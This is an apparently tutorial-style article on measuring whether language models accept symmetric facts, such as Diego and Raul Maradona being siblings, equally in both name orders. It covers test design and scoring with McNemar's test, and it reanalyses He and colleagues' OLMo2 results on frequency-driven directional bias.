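| Any version accepted | 84% | almost 100% |
| Majority accepted | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Average share accepted | 5% | 80% |
| All versions accepted | almost 0% | 0.03% |

The majority rule separates true from false best in this example. It does badly when most of an entity's aliases are obscure, because wrong answers for those aliases can outnumber right answers for the one name the model knows. Requiring a yes to every version is too strict with 36 versions, but it can work with a few. Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact only if it passes all four of their questions, two in each direction. It passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers to that question are right.

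The any-variant rule can also hide large differences between directions and exaggerate small ones. If a model accepts 36 versions forward and one backward, the rule treats the pair as consistent. If it accepts one version forward and none backward, the rule treats the pair as discordant, although the answers are almost identical. If answers to the 36 versions are independent, per-version acceptance rates of 30% forward and 10% backward become almost 100% and 98% under the rule, while rates of 2% and 1% become 52% and 30%.

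The average is a better default because it doesn't distort the gap in this way. The tester should also use the same names in both directions, so that "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Lalo Maradona?" is paired with "Does Lalo Maradona have a sibling named Diego Maradona?" Aliases that could refer to someone else should be removed. Nishida and colleagues dropped any alternative name that was also the main name of another Wikidata entry. "Maradona" alone wouldn't work here because it fits both brothers.

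### False pairs

The test needs false pairs as well as true ones, because a model that answers yes to everything would get every true pair right. The tester should ask about the false pairs in both directions too. Suppose a model accepts 80% of true pairs when the famous name comes first and 65% when it comes second, and accepts 20% and 5% of false pairs in the same two orders. The gap is 15 points for both true and false pairs, so it more likely reflects a tendency to answer yes when the famous name comes first than a difference in knowledge.

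This comparison only works if the false pairs resemble the true ones. "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Portugal?" is too easy, and so is a question that pairs Diego with someone from the twelfth century. *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) uses sets of 500 true and 500 false facts, and makes each false fact by replacing an entity with another of the same type.

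The names in true and false pairs should also be equally famous, and a simple way to ensure this is to swap partners between two true pairs. The footballer Ronaldinho has a less famous brother, Roberto de Assis. Swapping his brother with Diego Maradona's gives two false pairs, Diego Maradona with Roberto de Assis and Ronaldinho with Raul Maradona. Every name then appears once in a true pair and once in a false one, so a model can't use a name's fame to tell whether a pair is true.

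A model could still guess that Diego and Raul Maradona are siblings from their shared surname alone. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which builds true and false statements from Wikidata5M, drops any fact whose subject and object share a word. Doing the same here would remove the Maradonas and a large share of all sibling facts. The alternative is to add some false pairs that share a surname, such as Diego and his daughter Dalma Maradona. A model that accepts her as his sibling is relying on the name.

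The tester must also make sure that the false pairs are actually false. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) notes that a fact can be missing from a knowledge graph and still be true. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reduces this risk by using relations in which nearly every subject has just one object, so any other object is almost always wrong. *Sibling* and *shares a border with* don't qualify, so someone has to check those pairs by hand, though a map is enough for borders.

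### Paraphrases and separate conversations

Some disagreement between the two directions comes from wording, because models also change their answers when a question is rephrased. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on questions and careful paraphrases of them, with random sampling turned off. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for some models and question sets, the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong.

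To measure how often rewording alone changes the answer, the tester asks the forward question in a second wording, such as "Is one of Diego Maradona's siblings named Raul Maradona?" The second wording must keep the names in the same order. "Is Raul Maradona a sibling of Diego Maradona?" puts Raul first, so it is a backward question, even though it looks like a paraphrase. If the forward and backward answers disagree on 20% of pairs and the two forward wordings disagree on 15%, most of the 20% may be due to rewording.

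This kind of noise inflates the number of contradictions more than it inflates a directional bias. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons of two phrasings and found no significant difference in overall performance. That fits with Faghih and colleagues' results if the changes in individual answers mostly cancel out. The paraphrase control is therefore more important for measuring the rate of contradictions than for measuring a difference between the two directions.

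Each question should also go into a new conversation, as in Braun's study. If the backward question follows the forward one in the same chat, the chat already contains the model's answer accepting Raul as Diego's sibling, and the model only has to match it. It may also repeat a mistake. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced 70–90% of the errors in its multi-turn tests to earlier replies, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes invented details that carry over from turn to turn. Either way, the answers would agree more often than if the questions were asked separately. For the same reason, the tester should turn off any feature that gives a chatbot access to past conversations.

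### Room for "unknown"

A model that can only answer yes or no has to guess when it isn't sure, so some of its contradictions will come from guessing. Li and colleagues also allow "I don't know" and treat a refusal to answer as honest rather than wrong. But a cautious model can then avoid nearly all contradictions by rarely answering.

How often a model should decline depends on what a mistake costs. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) gives one point for a correct answer, none for declining and −*k* for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

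*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from answering, so answering pays only when *p* is at least *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4, the threshold is 80%.

Suppose a model has 85% confidence that Diego has a sibling named Raul and 75% confidence that Raul has a sibling named Diego. In a forced choice, it answers "yes" to both questions and looks consistent. If it follows the 80% rule, it answers "yes" to the first and "unknown" to the second, which reveals the difference. The prompt can include the rule. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) compared prompts that only allowed "I don't know" with prompts that also gave the penalty for a wrong answer, in one case 100 points.

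The two formats measure different things, so it is best to run both, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) does with its short factual questions. The forced choice gives a contradiction rate over all pairs. The version with "unknown" shows how many contradictions remain when the model can decline to answer, and the tester should also report the share of pairs it declined.

### Reasoning and web search

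Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and they may still do so out of view when told to reply with one word. Some can also search the web. Turning on either reasoning or search changes what the test measures.

| Reasoning | Search | What the test measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | Whether the model recalls the fact directly from either direction |
| On | Off | Whether it can reach the fact from what it has learned, given time |
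| On or off | On | Whether the model and its search tool together give consistent answers |

With reasoning on, a model asked about Raul can first recall what it knows about Diego and then work backwards. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning helped even with simple facts that don't need to be worked out. Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, accuracy on one set of questions rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning. Recalling related facts also helped, but when the model invented those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. So reasoning may remove some contradictions and add others.

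With search on, the model may find the same article about the Maradona family whichever brother the question names first. Agreement between its answers is then weak evidence of what the model has learned, although it matters to someone choosing a product. Calderon and colleagues define factual knowledge as the ability to answer without outside tools, and a test of the model itself should also exclude them.

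These controls multiply the number of requests. Two directions, two wordings, and a true and a false pair make eight questions, and running them with reasoning on and off makes 16. Using 36 combinations of names would raise that to 576 requests for the Maradonas alone. Even a large test can be inexpensive, though. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full set of questions, about 344,000 responses, at roughly $500 for a leading model. A tester with less to spend can test every pair using each entity's main name and try the aliases on only a random sample of pairs.

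## Scoring agreement between the two directions

Once a model has answered, each pair of equivalent facts falls into one of four groups. The model may accept the fact in both directions (TT), only forward (TF), only backward (FT) or in neither (FF). T means that the model said yes and F that it said no, whether or not the fact is true. Counting the pairs in each group gives a two-by-two table, such as this one for an imaginary model and 1,000 true facts:

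| | Backward accepted | Backward rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward accepted | TT = 600 | TF = 150 | 750 |
| Forward rejected | FT = 50 | FF = 200 | 250 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

### Three scores from one table

The disagreement rate is the share of pairs that are discordant. If *n* is the number of pairs,

disagreement rate = (TF + FT)/*n* = 200/1,000 = 20%.

The accuracy gap is the difference between the two kinds of discordant pair:

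accuracy gap = (TF − FT)/*n* = 100/1,000 = 10 percentage points.

The share of pairs accepted only in the forward direction minus the share accepted only in the backward direction equals the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 75% − 65% = 10 percentage points, because pairs accepted in both directions (TT) count towards both rates and cancel. This difference is a gap in accuracy because the facts are true, so accepting them is correct. Contradictions in opposite directions also cancel, so a model can have a gap of zero and still contradict itself often.

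The overlap score takes the facts that the model accepts in at least one direction and gives the share that it accepts in both:

overlap score = TT/(TT + TF + FT) = 600/800 = 75%.

This score depends on how many facts the model accepts as well as on how often it contradicts itself. With the same 200 discordant pairs, a model with 700 TT pairs would score 78%, and a model with only 100 would score 33%. A low overlap score may therefore just mean that the model accepts few of the facts.

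### Pairs with two wrong answers

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues define the overlap score for a single pair and then average over all pairs. For each pair, they divide "both answers right" by "at least one answer right", counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A TT pair scores 1/1 and a discordant pair scores 0/1, but an FF pair gives 0/0, which has no value. The tester has to decide what to do with these pairs, and the decision changes the result for the imaginary model considerably:

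| Treatment of FF pairs | Formula | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | TT/(TT + TF + FT) | 75% |
| Count them as 0 | TT/*n* | 60% |
| Count them as 1 | (TT + FF)/*n* | 80% |

The last option is 100% minus the disagreement rate. Any of the three is defensible, but readers can't compare overlap scores across reports without knowing which option each report used.

One way around the problem is to add up the counts and divide once at the end. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) describes a score of this kind, which Jiang and colleagues used in 2020 to compare a model's answers in two languages. This score is undefined only if the model gets every question wrong in both languages. With one answer per question, it gives the same result as leaving out the FF pairs.

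When a test uses several wordings per fact, the score also depends on how the results are averaged. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024), which uses Mruthyunjaya and colleagues' score to test synonyms and antonyms, averages over the wordings of each word pair, then over the word pairs. Suppose a tester uses ten wordings for each of two facts. The first fact comes out as TT nine times and TF once, and the second as TF once and FF nine times. If the tester leaves out the FF results, the two facts score 90% and 0%, for an average of 45%. Pooling the 11 remaining results instead gives 9/11, or 82%.

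### McNemar's test for directional bias

Even an unbiased model will rarely have exactly as many TF pairs as FT pairs. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Its statistic is

χ² = (TF − FT)²/(TF + FT).

If the model has no directional bias, each discordant pair is equally likely to be TF or FT. The statistic measures how far the actual split is from even. An unbiased model would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time (*p* < 0.05). For the imaginary model, the statistic is 100²/200 = 50, so chance is a very poor explanation for the split.

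The test detects directional bias, not inconsistency. The formula leaves out the TT and FF pairs, so the result doesn't depend on what share of all pairs is discordant. The table compares the imaginary model (A) with two others.

| Model | TT | TF | FT | FF | Disagreement rate | Accuracy gap | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 20% | 10 points | 50 |
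| B | 600 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 700 | 20 | 0 | 280 | 2% | 2 points | 20 |

Model B gives contradictory answers ten times as often as model C, but the test shows no significant bias in B and a highly significant bias in C. Treating "not significant" as "consistent" would therefore wrongly rank B as more consistent than C.

The test has several versions, which can give different results when there are few discordant pairs. The formula above is the asymptotic version, which uses an approximation for large numbers, while the exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these and other versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The asymptotic version exceeded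 that limit in 29% of the scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.4%. The exact version never exceeded the limit, but its rate was below 4% in every scenario, which is far too cautious and means that it misses real differences more often.

"The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data ..." recommends either the asymptotic version of the test or a compromise called the mid-*p* test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided *p*-value. An even split needs a slightly different formula. The mid-*p* test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the paper's scenarios. In one medical example with 22 discordant pairs, split 16 to 6, the asymptotic version gives *p* = 0.033, the mid-*p* version 0.035 and the exact version 0.053.

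The choice of test version can depend on the software. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a program library for comparing evaluation results, uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and a continuity-corrected version above that. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both. The choice hardly matters when there are hundreds of discordant pairs. If there are none, the asymptotic statistic is 0/0, and the tester should report that there were no contradictions to test.

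### What the published totals leave open

Many reports give only the two acceptance rates and a significance level. He et al. do this for their tests of marriages, in which OLMo2-32B accepted 70.9% of 1,005 facts (713) forward, with the more famous partner first, and 45.0% (452) backward. These rates show that the model favours one direction, but they give little information about how often it contradicts itself.

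Write *F* for the forward rate and *B* for the backward rate. Because *F* = (TT + TF)/*n* and *B* = (TT + FT)/*n*,

disagreement rate = *F* + *B* − 2TT/*n*.

The totals fix *F* and *B* but not TT. At most, TT can equal the smaller of the two totals, 452, if the model accepted forward every fact that it accepted backward. At least, it must be 713 + 452 − 1,005 = 160, because the two groups of accepted facts together exceed the number of facts by 160 and so must overlap by that much. Each extreme gives a complete table that matches the published totals:

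| | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TT | 452 | 160 |
| TF | 261 | 553 |
| FT | 0 | 292 |
| FF | 292 | 0 |
| Disagreement rate | 26% | 84% |
| Overlap score | 63% | 16% |
| χ² | 261 | 81 |

In general, the disagreement rate is at least the difference between *F* and *B*, and at most the smaller of *F* + *B* and 2 − *F* − *B*. These bounds are calculated from the published totals, and He and colleagues don't report them. An 84% rate is implausible, since it would mean that the model never rejected a fact in both directions, but the totals don't exclude it. The significance level doesn't narrow the range either, because *p* is far below 0.001 at both extremes.

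The problem is worse when the totals are nearly equal. For 700 marriages between two famous people, the same model accepted 66.6% forward and 67.3% backward, a difference of five facts, and the test found no significant bias. The model may still have answered many of these inconsistently, because the results allow anywhere from 1% to 66% of the pairs to be discordant. The maximum is 463 pairs, 229 TF and 234 FT. The minimum is seven, because five discordant pairs, all FT, would have given χ² = 5, which is significant.

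Medical researchers often face the same difficulty. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, note that two totals are enough when two groups are independent but not when their members are paired. They also show how to recover the missing table if the *p*-value appears as a number. The *p*-value gives χ², and rearranging McNemar's formula gives

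TF + FT = (TF − FT)²/χ².

In one example, 60 severely ill patients with a fungal infection were each matched with a similar patient without one. Of the infected patients, 70% died, compared with 50% of the others (*p* = 0.023). That is a difference of 12 deaths, and the *p* value corresponds to a χ² of about 5.15, so there were 12²/5.15 ≈ 28 discordant pairs, in which only one patient died. The infected patient must have died in 20 of these pairs and the uninfected patient in 8.

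The method would work for the 700 marriages if the exact *p*-value were available. A value of 0.50, for example, would imply 55 discordant pairs, or 8%. But He and colleagues mark significance only with stars or "NS", which is too coarse for this calculation. The method also fails when the two totals are identical, because *p* is then 1 regardless of how many pairs are discordant. The only reliable solution is to publish all four counts for each relation and each group of facts. This adds two numbers to the two totals, or one if the report already gives *n*.

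### A model that always says yes

A model that answers yes to every question puts every pair in TT. It gets a perfect result on all three measures, with a disagreement rate of 0%, an accuracy gap of 0 and an overlap score of 100%, even though its answers don't depend on the facts. A model that always answers no, an extreme form of the leaning toward no that Braun found, also has no disagreement and no accuracy gap, but its overlap score is undefined.

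A milder bias toward one answer also makes a model look more consistent. If a model answers at random and says yes with probability *p*, its two answers disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% for a model that says yes half the time but only 9.5% for one that says yes 95% of the time, even though both answer without using the facts.

The tester can detect a model that always answers yes by also testing false pairs. Their results go in a second two-by-two table, where the correct result is FF (rejected in both directions) and the always-yes model gets TT for every pair. For a single score, the tester can match each true pair with a similar false pair and count the set as passed only if the model accepts the true fact in both directions and rejects the false one in both.

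| Model | Disagreement rate on true pairs | Sets with all four answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always yes | 0% | 0% |
| Always no | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 6% |
| Perfect | 0% | 100% |

A model can fail a set either because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because its answers contradict each other. The combined score doesn't separate these causes, so it should be reported alongside the disagreement rate. The tester corrects the accuracy gap in the same way, by subtracting the gap on false pairs from the gap on true pairs.

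These corrections depend on the quality of the false pairs. In the related task of predicting facts missing from a knowledge graph, testers usually treat randomly altered versions of true facts as false. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh doubt that the resulting scores reflect how well the systems perform.

### Subtracting the effect of rewording

The tester can subtract the disagreement rate in the paraphrase control from the disagreement rate between the two directions. If answers disagree 20% of the time between the two directions and 15% of the time between two forward wordings, about 5 percentage points of the disagreement are due to direction.

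When a fact has more than two wordings, the tester can compare the answers for every pair, as *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) does for paraphrased questions. A fact with *k* wordings gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons.

It is better to measure paraphrases in both directions and subtract the average. To see why, take one fact and let *p* be the probability that the model accepts a randomly chosen forward wording, and *q* the probability for a backward wording. If the answers to different wordings are independent, the chances of disagreement are

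- two forward wordings: 2*p*(1 − *p*)
- two backward wordings: 2*q*(1 − *q*)
- one of each: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², which measures the effect of direction. It is zero when direction makes no difference and positive otherwise.

Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6. Answers to two forward wordings disagree 18% of the time, answers to two backward wordings 48%, and answers to one of each 42%. Subtracting the average of the first two rates, 33%, from the third leaves 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which is (*p* − *q*)². Subtracting only the forward rate would leave 24 points, and subtracting only the backward rate would leave −6, but an amount of disagreement can't be negative.

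The excess is a squared difference, so a small excess can correspond to a large difference between *p* and *q*. For example, an excess of 5 points over many facts corresponds to a typical difference of about 22 points, since the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22.

The forward and backward questions in this comparison should also differ in wording. If both use the same template, they share its quirks, while the two paraphrases don't, so the tester would subtract too much for the effect of wording.

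A final control is to ask the same forward questions twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. If the two runs of the forward questions produce a significant "directional bias", something is wrong with the scoring. The rate at which the two runs disagree also measures how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same.

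### Counting each pair once

For a symmetric relation, a graph may contain both (Ann, spouse, Ben) and (Ben, spouse, Ann). If the tester treats them as two separate facts, directional bias disappears from the results. Suppose the model accepts the marriage when Ann comes first and rejects it when Ben does:

| Recorded fact | Forward question | Backward question | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
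| (Ann, spouse, Ben) | Ann first: yes | Ben first: no | TF |
| (Ben, spouse, Ann) | Ben first: no | Ann first: yes | FT |

If the set contains both orders of every marriage and the model answers each question the same way both times, every discordant marriage adds one pair to TF and one to FT, so the two counts are equal. The accuracy gap and McNemar's statistic are zero by construction, however biased the model is. The disagreement rate and the overlap score don't change, but they seem more precise than they are because the set has twice as many pairs and no new information.

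Partial duplication reduces the bias but does not remove it. If half of model A's 1,000 pairs appeared in both orders, and those pairs were typical of the whole set, TF would be 175 and FT would be 125 out of 1,500 pairs. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 3.3, and χ² would fall from 50 to about 8.

After removing duplicates, the tester must decide which order counts as forward. If that choice is random, about half of model A's 150 TF pairs will become FT and about half of its 50 FT pairs will become TF, leaving roughly 100 of each. The tester needs a fixed rule that puts the same kind of entity first every time, such as the person whose name occurs more often in the training text. Alphabetical order is also fixed, but it can reveal only a bias related to the alphabet. The rule must not depend on the model's answers. If the tester called whichever direction the model accepted "forward",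 there would be no FT pairs, and any model that answered inconsistently would appear heavily biased. For inverse relations, the tester can order the pair by relation, for example by always putting *contains* first and *part of* second.

For the 700 marriages between two famous people, He and colleagues kept the order in which the graph recorded each marriage, and that order doesn't consistently put the more famous partner first. A preference for the more famous partner could therefore cancel out, and if many marriages appear in both orders, the two totals would be nearly equal by construction. So the similar totals of 66.6% and 67.3% are weak evidence that the order of the names makes no difference.

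### Confidence intervals and sample size

A disagreement rate from a sample of facts is only an estimate of the rate for the whole relation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving a standard error with every score. For a disagreement rate *d*,

standard error = √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*),

and the 95% confidence interval is *d* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For model A, that is 20% ± 2.5 points. The formula works badly for low rates in small samples. With 3 discordant pairs out of 100, it gives an interval that starts below zero. Chandrahas's library also offers the Wilson interval, which avoids this and runs from about 1% to 8.5% in this case.

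The accuracy gap needs a different formula, because the same facts appear in both directions. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* gives the variance for complete pairs. If *g* is the gap, then

standard error = √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*).

For model A, the gap is 10 points, with an interval from 7.3 to 12.7. Calculating this interval requires *d* as well as the two acceptance rates. Without *d*, the margin around the 26-point gap for the 1,005 marriages could be anywhere from 2.7 to 5.4 points.

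The same quantity determines how many pairs a tester needs. Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models, which also works for two directions of one model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap *g* at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²)/*g*².

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if *d* = 10% | If *d* = 20% | If *d* = 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
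| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 3,480 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 310 |

Testing a model that often contradicts itself takes more pairs, because discordant pairs make the gap noisier. The figures above are for the asymptotic test, and the exact test needs more pairs, especially in small samples. In Fagerland and colleagues' scenarios with a 25-point gap, the exact test needed about 49 pairs on average for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, compared with 42 for the asymptotic test and 43 for the mid-*p* test.

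Asking each question several times and averaging the answers also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but repeats could never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If the model answers without reasoning first, the tester may be able to read the probability it gives to "Yes" directly, which has the same effect as unlimited repeats.

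Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 51% in the forward direction and 49% in the backward direction will then contradict itself every time. The contradiction is real for anyone who uses the model at that setting, but it results from a difference of only two percentage points.

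A study with many tests will also find some bias by chance. Four relations, two question formats and four models make 32 tests, and we would expect one or two to reach *p* < 0.05 even if no model had any bias. Chandrahas's library can correct for this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. When Chandrahas applied it to nine models' published scores on a general knowledge test, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even with more than 14,000 questions.

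### Pairs that share an entity

All the formulas above assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a person or place often aren't. If a model tends to answer yes whenever Diego Maradona comes first, every pair that matches him with one of his siblings is likely to be TF, so those pairs are closer to one observation than to several.

Five siblings make ten pairs, so 100 such families would provide 1,000 pairs. In the worst case, the model would treat all ten pairs in a family alike, and the tester would have only 100 independent observations. With a disagreement rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 7.8 points, instead of the 2.5 points expected from 1,000 independent pairs. Miller found a similar effect on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

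The usual remedy is to treat each family as a cluster. A program draws whole families at random, with replacement, until it has as many families as the original set. It then recalculates the disagreement rate and the accuracy gap, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Different wordings and aliases of one fact also belong in the same cluster. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

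The ordinary McNemar test has the same weakness, and a cluster-based interval for the accuracy gap can replace it. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of directional bias.

Clusters are harder to define for borders and twin towns. France borders Germany, Germany borders Poland, and the chain continues across the continent, so almost every country would end up in a single cluster. A simple alternative is to select pairs at random, skipping any that contain a place already chosen, so that no two pairs share a place. This leaves far fewer pairs, since a country with nine neighbours can appear only once.

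## A worked case: spouse, sibling, twin-town and border facts in four models

He and colleagues took most of these steps with real data, and their tables are detailed enough for a reader to check the conclusions. They presented the study at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, and their code is in KRR-Oxford's *FactProbe* repository.

Their hypothesis was about entity frequency. They expected a model to accept a fact more readily when the entity that occurs more often in its training text comes first. In symbols, if count(*s*) ≫ count(*o*), then

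*P*(correct | *r*(*s*, *o*)) > *P*(correct | *r*(*o*, *s*)).

Here count(*s*) is the number of times the names of *s* occur in the training text, ≫ means "is much greater than", and *P*(correct | …) is the probability that the model judges the fact correct.

### Choosing the pairs

Six symmetric relations had more than 10,000 triples in Wikidata5M, but He and colleagues also needed many pairs that join a frequent entity to a rare one. They defined "frequent" as at least 100,000 occurrences and "rare" as at most 1,000. They looked for about 1,000 such pairs per relation, and four of the six relations had enough.

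| Relation | Triples in Wikidata5M | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twin town (P190) | 39,191 | Is *s* twinned with *o*? |
| Spouse (P26) | 40,971 | Is *s* married to *o*? |
| Sibling (P3373) | 54,960 | Does *s* have a sibling named *o*? |
| Shares a border with (P47) | 377,967 | Does *s* border with *o*? |

The cut-offs were a practical choice. About two-thirds of the entities with English names in Wikidata5M occur fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% occur more than 100,000 times.

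He and colleagues then grouped each relation's facts by how frequent the first and second entities are, in the order Wikidata5M records them. The triple (Diego Maradona, sibling, Raul Maradona) runs from frequent to rare. Other triples run from rare to frequent, and some join two frequent entities. When one entity was rarer, they also noted how often it occurs: up to 1,000 times, 1,000 to 10,000, or 10,000 to 100,000. They left out pairs of rare entities because there were too few, or the models accepted too few, for a meaningful comparison.

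### Counting names in 11 terabytes of text

The counts came from Dolma, an 11-terabyte text collection that Ai2 published. He et al. first tried software that picks out names in text, but it was either imprecise or far too slow. Instead, they searched Dolma for every name that Wikidata5M lists for an entity and added up the occurrences.

An ordinary search tool such as grep reads the whole collection each time. He and colleagues used an FM-index, which takes a long time to build but makes later searches very fast. A single word is enough to show the idea. Take every ending of "banana", sort the endings alphabetically, and note the letter that comes before each one:

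| Ending | Letter before it |
| --- | --- |
| a | n |
| ana | n |
| anana | b |
| banana | none |
| na | a |
| nana | a |

To count "ana", the program works backwards from its last letter. Three endings start with "a". Two of them have an "n" before them, so "na" occurs twice. Both endings that start with "na" have an "a" before them, so "ana" also occurs twice. Each letter of the search term takes one step, however long the text is. The index stores only the right-hand column, in compressed form, with running totals that let the program find the matching rows.

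Dolma's index took up 4 terabytes. He and colleagues timed searches for 100 entities on 64 processors, which took 20 minutes with the index and 20 hours with grep.

Counting how often an entity appears in Wikidata would be easier, and some earlier studies identified rare entities this way, but sorting pairs by these counts would put many pairs in the wrong group. Across Wikidata5M, the two sets of counts had a log-scale correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

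The Dolma counts have problems too. If an entity's names include both "Diego Maradona" and "Maradona", each mention of the full name counts twice. A search for "Jordan" finds the country, the river and the basketball player. The cut-offs for frequent and rare entities differ by a factor of 100, so small errors matter little, but an obscure person with a common short name could still be classed as frequent.

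Dolma was also not the main source of training text for these OLMo models, although Ai2's short article about the study, *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025), calls it "the actual training set". *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 95% of the text in the main stage of training came from DCLM-Baseline, another collection of web pages, and less than 3% came from Dolma. Both collections are mostly web text, so a name that is frequent in one is probably frequent in the other, but the counts are still estimates of what the models saw.

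Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted names in the actual training mix for a different test of OLMo 2 models, reported in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They found that "China" occurs 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times.

### Results for OLMo2-32B

The main model was OLMo2-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. A fact counted as accepted if the model said yes to it under any combination of the two entities' names. The table gives the question-format results for facts ranging from frequent to rare in Wikidata5M.

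| Relation | Occurrences of the rarer entity | Pairs | Accepted, frequent first | Accepted, rarer first | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spouse | up to 1,000 | 1,005 | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 |
| | 1,000–10,000 | 1,141 | 76.8% | 58.9% | 17.9 |
| | 10,000–100,000 | 858 | 75.2% | 66.2% | 9.0 |
| Sibling | up to 1,000 | 1,707 | 78.6% | 67.5% | 11.1 |
| | 1,000–10,000 | 887 | 84.4% | 79.6% | 4.8 |
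| | 10,000–100,000 | 744 | 84.3% | 83.6% | 0.7 (not significant) |
| Twin town | up to 1,000 | 894 | 17.6% | 11.0% | 6.6 |
| | 1,000–10,000 | 1,667 | 21.9% | 11.3% | 10.6 |
| | 10,000–100,000 | 3,383 | 23.8% | 18.0% | 5.8 |
| Border | up to 1,000 | 12,718 | 14.7% | 14.1% | 0.6 (not significant) |
| | 1,000–10,000 | 6,132 | 41.3% | 38.5% | 2.8 |
| | 10,000–100,000 | 4,397 | 50.7% | 48.5% | 2.2 |

In every row, the model accepted more facts when the more frequent entity came first. For marriages and siblings, the gap also shrinks steadily as the rarer person becomes better known. The hypothesis predicts this, because the two people's frequencies are then closer. The trend is better evidence for the hypothesis than any single gap, since a quirk of the template would probably affect all three rows alike.

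The results for places fit the hypothesis less well. The twin-town gap rises before it falls, and the border gap is smallest where it should be largest. When the model judged statements instead of answering questions, the twin-town gap did shrink steadily, from 9.6 points to 1.8, but none of the border gaps was significant.

OLMo2-32B often contradicted itself about the rarest border facts, with no clear lean towards either order. The gap between the two orders was only 0.6 points, which, allowing for rounding, means that the model accepted at least 64 more facts with the frequent place first. McNemar's test did not find this difference significant, so there must have been at least 64²/3.84 ≈ 1,067 discordant pairs (about 8% of all pairs), in which the model accepted the fact in one order but not the other. Because the model accepted few of these facts, the discordant pairs must make up at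 least 45% of those it accepted in at least one order. He and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from their totals.

### The other three models

He and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo2-13B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Each cell in the table below gives the share of facts the model accepted when the frequent entity came first, then the share when the rare one came first. All figures are for the rarest group and the question format.

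| Relation | OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spouse | 70.9% / 45.0% | 33.7% / 14.6% | 73.7% / 55.4% | 32.0% / 22.1% |
| Sibling | 78.6% / 67.5% | 40.8% / 37.4% | 88.4% / 69.2% | 58.2% / 44.9% |
| Twin town | 17.6% / 11.0% | 3.2% / 1.5% | 88.8% / 86.8% | 39.3% / 37.5% |
| Border | 14.7% / 14.1% | 3.1% / 2.2% | 41.2% / 46.0% | 4.8% / 5.7% |

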